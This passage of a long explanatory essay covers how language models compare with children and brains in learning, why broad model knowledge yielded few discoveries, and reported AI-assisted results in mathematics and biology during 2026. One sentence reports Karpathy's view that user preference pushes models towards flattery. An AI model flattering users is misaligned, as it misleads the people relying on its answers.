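The totals are close, but they depend heavily on the data rate assumed for each fibre. In a 2024 version, LeCun assumed ten bytes a second and a smaller model, and calculated that the child had received about 50 times as much data as the model. He concludes that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text", and favours a design built around learning to predict the physical world.

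One objection is that most of what a child sees is repetitive. A kitchen looks almost the same from one second to the next, and both eyes see nearly the same view. LeCun's method would count four years of staring at a wall the same as four years of play. If 99% of the visual data were redundant, the child's total would fall to about 10¹² bytes. Text is redundant too, but probably less so. The small model mentioned earlier, with a loss of 2.9, could in principle compress each token to about 4.2 bits, roughly a sixth of LeCun's three bytes.

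LeCun replies that redundancy is useful because a system that learns by prediction needs patterns to find. Pure noise can't be compressed, and there is nothing to learn from it. This is a good reply to the charge that the visual data are worthless. But it also means that the number of bytes, which the comparison relies on, doesn't measure how much there is to learn.

Blind children are a harder case for the argument. LeCun says that they get their data through touch, but touch seems to supply much less. Corniani and Saal estimated in 2020 that about 230,000 nerve fibres carry touch signals from the whole skin. At one byte a second each, they would carry 1.3 × 10¹³ bytes by the age of four, about a ninth of the figure for sight. Yet children born blind learn to talk and reason, and many grow up to do skilled work with their hands. They can even learn about sight from other people's words.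 In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that people born blind largely agreed with sighted people about which kinds of things have a consistent colour and why.

So the volume of sensory data can't be the most important factor. A more promising version of LeCun's argument would be based on the fact that children, blind or sighted, act on things and find out what happens. A child who squeezes a wet glass learns how hard to hold the next one. No amount of text or video of other people's hands provides that experience, although both may help.

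Developers now train many models on images and sound as well as text, and recordings of robots are another source of data. Across 21 language models, Playground found that those with higher scores on coding tests usually controlled robots better too, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). This is evidence against the idea that skill with symbols is useless in the physical world. But GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of beating a rival at robot tasks were about nine times what its coding scores would predict. Playground believes that developers have started training models specifically to control robots, though public results can't confirm it. If so, LeCun may be right that text would never be enough, and the companies he criticised may now agree.

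## Combining fields: why did so much knowledge yield so few discoveries?

In a 2023 question to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models had memorised nearly everything people have written, yet had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* reprints the question and its medical example. Patel argued that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered so much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a possible cure.

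People have made discoveries in roughly this way. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, read that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually thick blood. Separate papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Almost nobody had cited both groups of papers, so Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. A language model's training data includes both groups and thousands of other pairs like them.

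### Skill, questions and idle thought

Amodei answered that the models' skill was still too low and that scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) would raise it. But he admitted that he could not fully explain why the models' knowledge had not already given them an advantage. The economist Tyler Cowen quipped in 2023 that the models had made connections between fields and "we just haven't asked them". He later became less sure of this.

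In a 2025 essay, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blamed the kind of skill that developers were training. He compared models to excellent students, who answer other people's questions well, whereas Copernicus had to doubt what every textbook of his time taught. Wolf had been a top student but found that he was a mediocre researcher, so he did not expect higher exam scores to fix the problem.

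The writer Gwern suggested in *LLM Daydreaming* that models lack continual learning and spontaneous thought. Their weights stay fixed, so they resemble people with amnesia who cannot form new memories, and Gwern knows of no such person who produced a major new idea. Models also compute only when someone gives them a task, whereas a person's mind wanders. The resulting thoughts are usually trivial, but very occasionally one may be a brilliant idea about something the person had not thought about for years.

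Gwern's proposed remedy is a program that daydreams:

1. It draws two items at random from a store of facts.
2. One model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a contradiction or a problem they share.
3. Another model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. If the scores are high, the program adds the idea to the store, where a later draw can combine it with something else.

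Because of the last step, the loop only has to combine two things at a time. If a discovery needs three facts, the program can combine two of them and add the third later, as long as the first combination was interesting enough to keep. The loop also relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce, just as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to make one.

Most pairs yield nothing useful, so the loop would be expensive. Gwern guesses, from how much idle thinking people seem to do, that it might take up to 20 units of daydreaming for every unit of ordinary work. At that ratio, an answer that now costs $1 would cost about $21. Few customers would pay that for an occasional insight, but developers might if they could use the insights to train a cheaper model. The 20 is a guess about brains, not a measurement of any program, so the $21 is only an illustration.

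### Half a million pairs of fields

Robin Hanson, another economist, gives a more optimistic account of what broad knowledge is worth. On the blog Overcoming Bias he says that most of his own contributions came from applying what one field knows to the problems of another. Each of N fields can pair with N − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting every pair twice:

pairs = N(N − 1) / 2

Someone who knows 5 fields has 10 pairs of fields to explore. A model with knowledge of 1,000 fields has 499,500 pairs, almost 50,000 times as many from only 200 times as many fields.

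Hanson suggests having models examine pairs of distant fields, look for contradictions between them, work out a consistent view and repeat. He thinks people have neglected this for social reasons. For example, economists may know only the popular version of an idea from biology and object when someone uses the expert version. Conference organisers invite the most prestigious people from each field, who seldom work on the overlap. These social pressures should not deter a program, which has no career to protect. But Hanson expects many obstacles and says models may not yet reason well enough.

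Each pair is only a place to look for a good idea. Suppose a program produces one idea for each of the 499,500 pairs, and one idea in 10,000 is good. That makes about 50 good ideas. A critic that keeps 90% of the good ideas and rejects 99% of the rest will pass about 45 good ideas and 5,000 bad ones. These figures are invented, but a similar imbalance is likely whenever good ideas are rare. A computer can pick out the good ideas overnight if they come with formal proofs, but if they are treatments for Raynaud's syndrome, somebody has to run about 5,000 trials.

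Recent tests suggest that models are still fairly weak at producing research ideas and at judging them. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with the papers that people in those areas published in 2026. The proposals' ideas matched the papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. Models often picked the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approach. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

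Zhong and colleagues checked whether a test like this penalizes originality, since a connection that nobody else made would match no human paper. They asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals that matched no human paper got the worst reviews, so most of them were probably not good ideas that people had overlooked. The models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and the best models may do better.

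*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research ideas, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research on which experienced researchers had a clear preference. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with that preference 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. A critic with that accuracy would leave many bad ideas in Gwern's store.

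### The Riemann hypothesis

A weak critic matters least in mathematics, where a proof checker can take over. The field's most famous open problem was a hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. A standard formula predicts 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error at one million is at most about 550, and that the error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) determine these errors. He proposed that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line.

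In August 2026 Jarred Sumner set Claude to work on the problem. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line to 67.2%. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and gave the checking to 60 subordinate agents. One of these agents took its instructions from Claude rather than from a person. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* describes how Claude found that the suggested approach yielded nothing and then reached a result by a different one.

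This is much like Gwern's loop, except that the search had a target. Anthropic calls Claude's result an unintended by-product of the original request. People still had a large part in it. The paper lists Claude as its author but credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that none of these approaches could lead to the hypothesis itself.

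On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had used a different approach to prove the hypothesis and a generalised version of it. Their proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier, related problem, in which functions take the place of whole numbers. The method uses multiplicity, which is how many times over a function equals zero at a point. For example, x² has a double zero at x = 0, and one can tell because its slope is also zero there. Whole numbers have no slope, so the method had no obvious counterpart for them.

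As a substitute, Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. The proof chains together about √x of them for a sum of length x, or a thousand when x is a million. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the proof also needs tools from the study of symmetries among the solutions of equations, and more traditional analysis then turns the resulting bound into a statement about the zeros.

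In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure this breadth by dividing mathematics into 35 fields and assigning the steps of five computer-checked proofs to them. The steps of the Riemann proof were as spread out as if they had been divided evenly among 12 fields. This was the widest spread of the five proofs, which included one of Fermat's Last Theorem. When one step of the Riemann proof relied on another, the two came from different fields 29% of the time, also the highest share of the five. Zador, a neuroscientist, warns that he is not a mathematician and that software sorted the steps. A proof that has to build much of its own background in Lean may also seem broader than one that can borrow it from a library.

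In March the mathematician Terence Tao had told Patel that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Zador says that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. If so, it is a strong candidate for the kind of connection Patel was asking about, but mathematicians will have to understand the proof better before they can say how new its connections are.

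It is less clear who made the connection. In Alpöge's account, reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student. He steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right analogous situation, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude suggested the chain of √x lifts. The timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so another company's AI system supplied part of the starting point. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required its human guide's expertise.

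Software checked the proof before people could. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day the organisations behind Lean had announced that it passed their checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running all 175,187 files through Lean's own checker and the relevant parts through a second checker written independently by other programmers. The proof passed both. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version about 220 times shorter.

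Understanding the proof is taking longer. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's guide to it ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not fully prove. Part of the difficulty is that few people know all the fields the proof uses. Solving the problem may not have required such breadth. Williams notes that Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 900-page draft of a rival proof, written without AI, which mathematicians are still checking.

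### Curves with many solutions

The record for elliptic curves is a useful contrast, because there the important connection was already twenty years old. These curves have equations such as

y² = x³ − 2

Mathematicians look for points on elliptic curves whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. On the curve y² = x³ − 2, one such point is x = 3, y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The line that touches the curve at that point crosses it again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which are also fractions. Repeating constructions of this kind yields every such point on the curve. One starting point is enough, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 31 needs 31 independent starting points. Nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

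Mathematicians took 18 years to get from a curve of rank at least 28 to one of rank at least 29, which they found in 2024. In September 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell presented curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days of each other. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that they used an unreleased version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, though both already knew the subject well. A month later, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mathstodon.

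All these AI-assisted searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). The technique combines fields by applying geometry to a problem about whole numbers: it finds curves as slices through higher-dimensional shapes. But Elkies made that connection, and the problem had been popular for decades. Claude contributed a better search. The result was easy to judge because a computer can check that 31 points lie on a curve and are independent of one another.

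Cowen's quip fits this case better than any other, since a simple request was apparently enough. But the models of 2023 probably could not have done the same. Experts had been using computers to look for such curves the whole time, and someone would probably have noticed if the older models could find them.

### An enzyme system and an unpublished finding

Biology is closer to Patel's original example. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. A single agent would have needed about 20,000 hours, or more than two years of continuous work, to do the same amount.

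Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Anthropic had told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

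Both accounts could be true. Independent discovery is common in science, and two groups that search the same databases for systems like CRISPR may well find the same one. In that case the agents did real work but were not first. If the biologists at Anthropic chose where to look, they deserve some of the credit the announcement gave to Claude. Settling this would take a full record of the instructions people gave the agents.

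Even by Anthropic's account, the agents do not seem to have joined distant fields. Searching genomes for relatives of a known system is an established method, and the agents' advantage was that they could do so much of it. Any judgement is also incomplete, because in early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. Finding out whether an enzyme cuts DNA, for example, requires experiments on the molecules themselves and can't be done by a proof checker like the one that accepted 17 million lines of mathematics within a day.

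### Choosing the next experiment

When experiments are slow, a researcher who needs fewer of them has a large advantage. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and measures the last two. It sets eight problems in AI research, such as choosing better training data. The model being tested proposes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs it and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on a single high-end processor.

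Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two on each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each as the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it could typically reach in about 17 hours of computing a result that took the expert 40 hours. Its average cost was about a thirtieth of the human cost. The estimate of efficiency is imprecise because there were only eight problems, but the whole confidence interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, is above the human standard.

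The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. So models have mostly become quicker at reaching good results. The problems also had quick feedback and a numerical score, which most of biology lacks.

The poor results in IdeaTaste are compatible with those in TasteVal because the two tests measure different skills. In TasteVal, a person has already chosen the problem and decided how to score the answer, and the model can learn from each experiment before planning the next. In IdeaTaste, the model has to choose a problem and commit to an approach without trying anything. A good human researcher would find that harder too, but it is the part of research taste that Wolf thought models lacked.

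### What is left of Patel's question

Patel had revised his views a week before the Riemann announcement. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason he changed his mind was the speed of progress in mathematics.

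The question as Patel first put it is out of date, because models have now contributed to several important discoveries. In May 2026, as Quanta Magazine notes, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The 3-SAT algorithms followed in October. The Riemann proof, at least, seems to have depended on combining fields. Amodei was right that more skilled models would do this, but scale was not the only cause, since developers also changed how they train models and began to run them in large teams. Gwern was right that the search would involve a lot of expensive failure, but amnesia turned out to be less of an obstacle than it looked, because a model with fixed weights can do a lot with notes and a large context window.

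Wolf's objection has held up better. Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis, number theorists had been looking for high ranks for decades, and biologists already wanted relatives of CRISPR. The August result on the zeros is a partial exception, because Claude found something worth proving while failing to prove something else, as human researchers often do. But mathematicians had cared about the subject since 1859, and finding a new result on a famous problem is easier than recognising that an obscure problem matters.

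Patel's medical example also remains unanswered. The 12 fields in Zador's count are all branches of mathematics, which share a language and a standard of proof, and the enzyme search stayed within genomics. None of these cases resembles Swanson's fish oil work, in which he used a fact from one literature to solve a practical problem in another. Williams suggests that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not carry over far beyond mathematics and code.

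A less discouraging explanation is that models are already proposing such connections and nobody has tested them. Swanson needed a trial with real patients, and a hospital can't run thousands of trials to find the few ideas that work. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could give a model only the medical literature up to some past date, have it rank its best proposals for treatments, and count how many of the top twenty later succeeded in trials. The model's training data would have to stop at the same date, because later data might contain the answers. If the model did no better than a specialist with access to the same literature, the problem would be the model rather than the shortage of trials.

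## Does learning by prediction make a model like a brain?

How a system learned is a less reliable guide to what it is like than it seems. Every language model, including the one that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, began by learning to predict the next token of a text. Sceptics often take this as a reason to think that such a model can't really be reasoning. Other people see it as a similarity between models and us, because brains may also learn by prediction.

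### Alexander's levels

The journalist Kelsey Piper defended language models by pointing to everything that happens after pretraining, and commenters replied that the later training only adds layers to a next-token predictor. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that these sceptics confuse levels of explanation. He thinks their argument fails even for pretraining. The table sets out his comparison.

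| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | AI companies, which want profitable products |
| Inner process | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| Ordinary thinking | Carrying the one, expecting a tiger to pounce | Using a similar model of the world |
| Low-level mechanism | Patterns of brain activity shaped like a doughnut | Patterns of network activity shaped like a helix |

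The genome could not contain everything a person needs to know, such as the vocabulary of their native language or their mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn from experience. AI companies likewise gave up on writing out the answers by hand and wrote learning algorithms instead.

At the next level, the learner improves by predicting. Alexander argues that good predictions require knowledge of whatever is being predicted. Someone who knows that tigers pounce and bite can better predict the roar, the leap and the pain when they meet one. A child who can add will predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", though Alexander admits that this example oversimplifies how children learn arithmetic.

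A mind's thoughts need not be about the process that shaped it. Evolution selected human brains for their effects on reproduction, but a monk can take a vow of celibacy, and people doing long division are not thinking about sex. Nor do they feel that they are predicting their next sensation. Alexander concludes that a model doing long division need not be thinking about which token is likely to come next.

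His best example is a real next-token prediction task. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. Suppose a line can hold 80 characters and already has 74. If the next word has eight letters, it won't fit, so the next token should be a line break. Claude has to compare the number of characters so far with the width of the line, and allow for a word it hasn't written yet. It also has to infer the character counts, because its input consists of tokens.

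By Alexander's account, which he calls half-hearted, Claude represents the number of characters so far in a line as a position on a helix in six dimensions, and it compares two counts by rotating one helix against another. This is a compromise between two simpler methods. Claude could use a separate internal signal for each position, but a line of a hundred characters would then take a hundred signals, which would be wasteful. It could also use a single signal that grows with each character, but networks can't reliably handle such fine differences in one value. A clock face gives a rough idea of how the comparison could work. If one hand shows the characters used and the other shows the width of the line, the angle between them shows how much room is left.

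So a process that only rewarded good predictions produced a mechanism for measuring and comparing lengths. The closest human example Alexander gives is a group of cells that help people keep track of where they are. The activity of these cells forms the doughnut in the table. People are not aware of this doughnut, and Claude could not describe its helices if a user asked.

### What the argument leaves open

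Alexander's argument rebuts the claim that a system trained only to predict can do nothing that deserves to be called thinking. The reasoning behind that claim would also imply that people are only machines for surviving and reproducing. Keller and Eisenmann used evolution to make much the same point about simple objectives.

But this doesn't show that language models think. A spam filter also learns from a simple objective, and hardly anyone believes it understands email. A system trained on a simple objective may or may not think, so we have to look at what the training produced.

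The argument also doesn't show that the products are alike, since one process can produce very different things, as evolution did with octopuses and oak trees. Even with identical learning rules, a brain that predicts sights, sounds and the feel of its own movements could end up very different from a network that predicts text. The doughnut and the helix are weak evidence of likeness, because any system that tracks a smoothly changing quantity needs a compact way to represent it, and a curved shape is a natural choice. Researchers can get much better evidence by comparing recordings of brains and models directly. Alexander himself expects the algorithms to differ somewhat and allows that some of the differences may be important.

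Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, warns against a related mistake: concluding that people must think like language models because the models write like people. Similar sentences can come from very different processes. Capraro accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and objects only to treating these partial similarities as a general account of the mind. This is not a direct reply to Alexander, who doesn't argue from similar sentences. But his claim that thinking looks much the same in people and models needs evidence from inside both, and he offers only one example from each.

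### How secure is predictive coding?

Alexander's comparison also depends on predictive coding being roughly true of the brain. He reports that neuroscientists increasingly see it as a key organising principle. In a well-known version, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, higher areas of the visual system send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower areas send back whatever the predictions got wrong. For a single signal, such as the brightness of a patch of wall, the correction might look like this:

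error = input − prediction

new prediction = old prediction + rate × error

If the prediction is 10, the input is 14 and the rate is 0.1, the error is 4 and the new prediction is 10.4. The brain would make such corrections on two timescales. Changes in neurons' activity determine what the person sees within a fraction of a second, while changes in synapses improve future predictions over much longer periods. Adjusting a model's weights in pretraining resembles the slower process.

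The theory is influential but not settled. Rao and Ballard's model reproduced a puzzling property of some visual neurons, which respond less to a line when it extends beyond a certain length. According to the theory, the longer line is easier to predict from its surroundings and so produces less prediction error. Many experiments have also found stronger brain responses to unexpected sights and sounds, but some of these results may instead occur because neurons respond less over time to repeated input.

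Critics also complain that the broadest versions of the theory can fit almost any result. If the brain worked only to avoid prediction errors, people should be happiest in a dark, silent room. Defenders reply that people are built to expect food, company and movement, so the room would soon violate their predictions. That may be right, but the theory predicts very little if theorists can add a new expectation whenever people do something unexpected.

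Language models and brains also differ in how corrections reach the connections. Developers train language models with backpropagation, which computes the error at the final output and works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed. Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain does exactly this, since a synapse seems to have access only to nearby activity. In predictive coding, each area can use its own errors. This difference may matter less than it seems, because James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that, under certain conditions, a predictive coding network makes nearly the same adjustments as backpropagation.

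Even if predictive coding were correct, it would not make people resemble language models in general. Capraro notes that many versions of the theory give the body and action a central role. People can make a prediction come true by moving, as when they expect to feel a cup in their hand and reach for it. During pretraining, a model can't change the text it is predicting.

### Ghosts and zebras

Andrej Karpathy (2025) thinks the differences matter more than the likeness. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, he says that developers are summoning ghosts rather than building animals, meaning that the models are imperfect replicas of people, distilled from the documents people left behind.

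Karpathy gives the example of a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It can't have learned this by trial and error that quickly, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. The neuroscientist Zador gives similar examples in a set of slides, including mice that dig the burrow typical of their species without learning the design from their parents. A network starts pretraining with random weights, so it has no inherited skills. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to make a network capable of learning from trial and error.

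Alexander compares pretraining to what a person learns in a lifetime, and the companies to evolution. Karpathy thinks pretraining also does some of what evolution did for humans. If he is right, comparing a model's training text with one person's lifetime of reading is unfair, because the person started with the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection.

In his interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel objected that evolution can't have given people much knowledge, because the genome is too small. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which at two bits each take up less than one gigabyte. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so the genome has about one bit for every 16,000 of them. The weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up about 810 gigabytes, around a thousand times as much as the genome. Patel suggested that evolution gives people an algorithm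 for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge.

Karpathy accepted much of this but replied that as a network learns facts in pretraining, it also develops general procedures, such as the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its context window. He would like to keep the procedures and remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects that models rely too much on what they remember and do badly on problems that go beyond it. This would be an odd way to make a polymath, because if it worked, the model would lose some coverage but get better at learning new fields.

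### Why selection might make models jagged

In *The space of minds*, Karpathy lists several differences between animals and language models. They are made of different materials and learn by different rules. Animals also have bodies and keep learning throughout life, while a model starts each conversation with the same fixed weights. But he thinks the most important difference is the pressure that shaped them, because it determines what each kind of system becomes.

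Evolution favoured animals that could find food, avoid predators and deal with rivals, and a serious failure at any one of these could be fatal. Pretraining rewards a model for imitating text, reinforcement learning rewards it for solving tasks developers have chosen, and companies then prefer versions that users like. Karpathy thinks this last pressure encourages flattery. None of these pressures penalises a single weakness as severely as evolution did.

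A simple calculation with two hypothetical systems and ten challenges shows why this could produce a jagged profile. The first system always succeeds at nine of the challenges but succeeds at the tenth only 10% of the time. The second succeeds at each challenge 90% of the time.

| | Strong at nine, weak at one | 90% at everything |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 91% | 90% |
| Chance of surviving all ten | 10% | 35% |

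A developer judging by the average would choose the uneven system, but the even one would be more likely to survive in a dangerous environment. The numbers are invented, and real evolution is more forgiving, since animals survive plenty of failures. But the calculation shows how training could leave a glaring weakness uncorrected while steadily improving the score it optimises.

Animals' abilities are uneven too, but mostly in skills their ancestors didn't need, because natural selection evens out only the abilities that affect survival and reproduction. Moths are superb fliers but circle lamps, because there were no electric lights for most of their evolution. People are bad at multiplying large numbers in their heads for a similar reason. Since we judge models on tasks that matter to us, we notice the gaps in their abilities much more than the gaps in our own.

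Some failures also have a more immediate cause. Karpathy's example is that models struggled to count the r's in "strawberry", because the network receives tokens rather than individual letters. Selection helps to explain why this weakness lasted, since a model could be very useful without counting letters. It also suggests that developers will fix whatever their customers complain about. That is some reason to expect fewer embarrassing gaps, but not to expect the models' overall mix of strengths and weaknesses to become human.

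Karpathy thinks that developers might gradually make models less ghostly and more like animals, or that models might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds.

### Learning from consequences

Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, objects to the way language models begin learning. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, as a baby does when it waves its hands and moves its eyes without being given examples of the correct movements. Sutton accepts that animals learn to predict, but he denies that imitation is one of the basic ways they learn.

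Karpathy agrees with Sutton that watching someone act doesn't show a child which muscle movements to make. A child who watches a parent tie a shoelace sees only the result of the parent's movements and has to find the right ones by practice. Similarly, hearing a word doesn't reveal how to move the tongue. In pretraining, by contrast, the data contain the exact token that the network should have produced. The closest human equivalent Karpathy can think of is an adult holding a child's hand to guide a spoon to the child's mouth. This is rare, and he doubts that even then the child learns in quite the way a network does.

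Patel suggested that next-token prediction already involves guessing what comes next and learning from surprise. Sutton replied that the token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. A person predicts the world's response when, for example, they expect a joke to please a friend, tell it, and learn from the friend's silence.

 A network in pretraining never gets that silence, because nothing it predicts affects the text.

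Both seem partly right, because developers use the same probabilities in two ways. During pretraining, the network guesses how a sentence will continue, much as people do when they listen. When the model writes, it uses its guesses to choose its own words. A person who talked like this would say whatever they expected someone else to say, regardless of what it might achieve.

Patel's best objection comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from finding the animal to preparing the meat safely, and no one could work them all out alone. Young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial and error. He thinks understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding people.

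For a polymath, the addition is large, because nearly everything an expert in five fields knows came from other people. There is also evidence that humans copy more readily than their relatives do. In a 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, young children who watched someone open a transparent puzzle box copied even the steps that plainly did nothing, while chimpanzees tended to skip them. The children still had to find their own hand movements, so Sutton and Karpathy could be right about how people learn movements while Henrich is right about where their knowledge comes from.

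Sutton's criticism also applies less to the later stages of training. When a model writes a function to find a median and gets a reward for passing the tests, it learns from the consequences of its actions. Sutton granted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is more like computation, whereas facts about the world have to come from experience. The uneven record of discoveries in mathematics and biology fits that distinction fairly well. He has since put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

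### Can a model outgrow the people it predicts?

Learning to predict human text could still make models think more like humans. A worked sum in a textbook shows the carried digits, so a network that has learned to carry digits will predict the sum well. But text records only part of the thinking behind it, and predicting the text may require work that the writer never did.

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) illustrates this with a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. To write the line "3127, 53, 59", a person can choose 53 and 59 and multiply them. A network that predicts the line from left to right is given 3127 first and has to find its factors. This is tedious with small numbers. With primes hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still easy, but no known method for an ordinary computer can recover the factors in a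 reasonable time.

Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write, though in less extreme ways. A scientist runs an experiment and copies down the result, but a network predicting the paper would have to predict how the experiment turned out. A writer may spend a day on a paragraph that the network has to predict one token at a time. Even people's mistakes can be hard to predict, and an actor can know exactly which errors someone will make without being prone to them.

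Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, concludes that training on human text does not limit a model to human ability, because a model at that level could still predict the text much better. This seems right, but it is a claim about the task, not about what any actual network will achieve. A network can greatly reduce its average prediction error by learning grammar and common facts, but learning to factor numbers would hardly reduce it, because that skill helps with only a few rare lists.

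He also concludes that it would be surprising if models thought as people do, because their task is different from being human and harder. Several readers disputed the word "harder". A brain that perfectly predicted the signals from its own eyes would also need superhuman knowledge, because those signals depend on the weather and on what other people are about to do. Both people and models predict imperfectly. The difference between their tasks is a better reason than the difficulty of either task to expect them to think differently.

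A chess experiment shows that a model can outperform everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict the next character in written records of online games, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. One network learned only from players rated up to 1,000, and another only from players rated up to 1,300. Both reached a rating of around 1,500 in games against a standard chess program. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should take about 95% of the points.

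The networks managed this only when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. In the usual formula, a move with probability p gets a new probability proportional to

p^(1/temperature)

Suppose that 40% of weak players find the right move in some position, and the other 60% divide equally among six blunders. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator of these players makes the right move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling them to add up to 100%, which raises the right move's share to 73%. Close to zero, the imitator plays it almost every time. In effect, the players vote on each move, and the right one wins here because the votes for mistakes are split.

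Voting doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of the players fall into the same trap, lowering the temperature makes the imitator fall into it more often. This may be related to why a third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves, so a vote probably had less random error to remove. For the network trained on the weakest players, most of the benefit came from a few positions where the choice of move made a large difference.

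The experiment shows that an imitator can be better than its sources, but it is not evidence of a new way of thinking. The network played like the people it had learned from, but with fewer errors. A 1,500-rated player is not unusual, and Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

Reinforcement learning can take a system further from its human sources, because it rewards whatever works. Karpathy mentions AlphaZero, a program that learned Go without studying human games and beat AlphaGo, which had first learned from them. AlphaZero is an imperfect guide to language models, because Go is a small, closed world and language models still begin with trillions of tokens of mostly human-written text. They will probably combine the human concepts and phrasing they learn first with less familiar methods wherever developers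 can reward success directly.

### Is human intelligence general?

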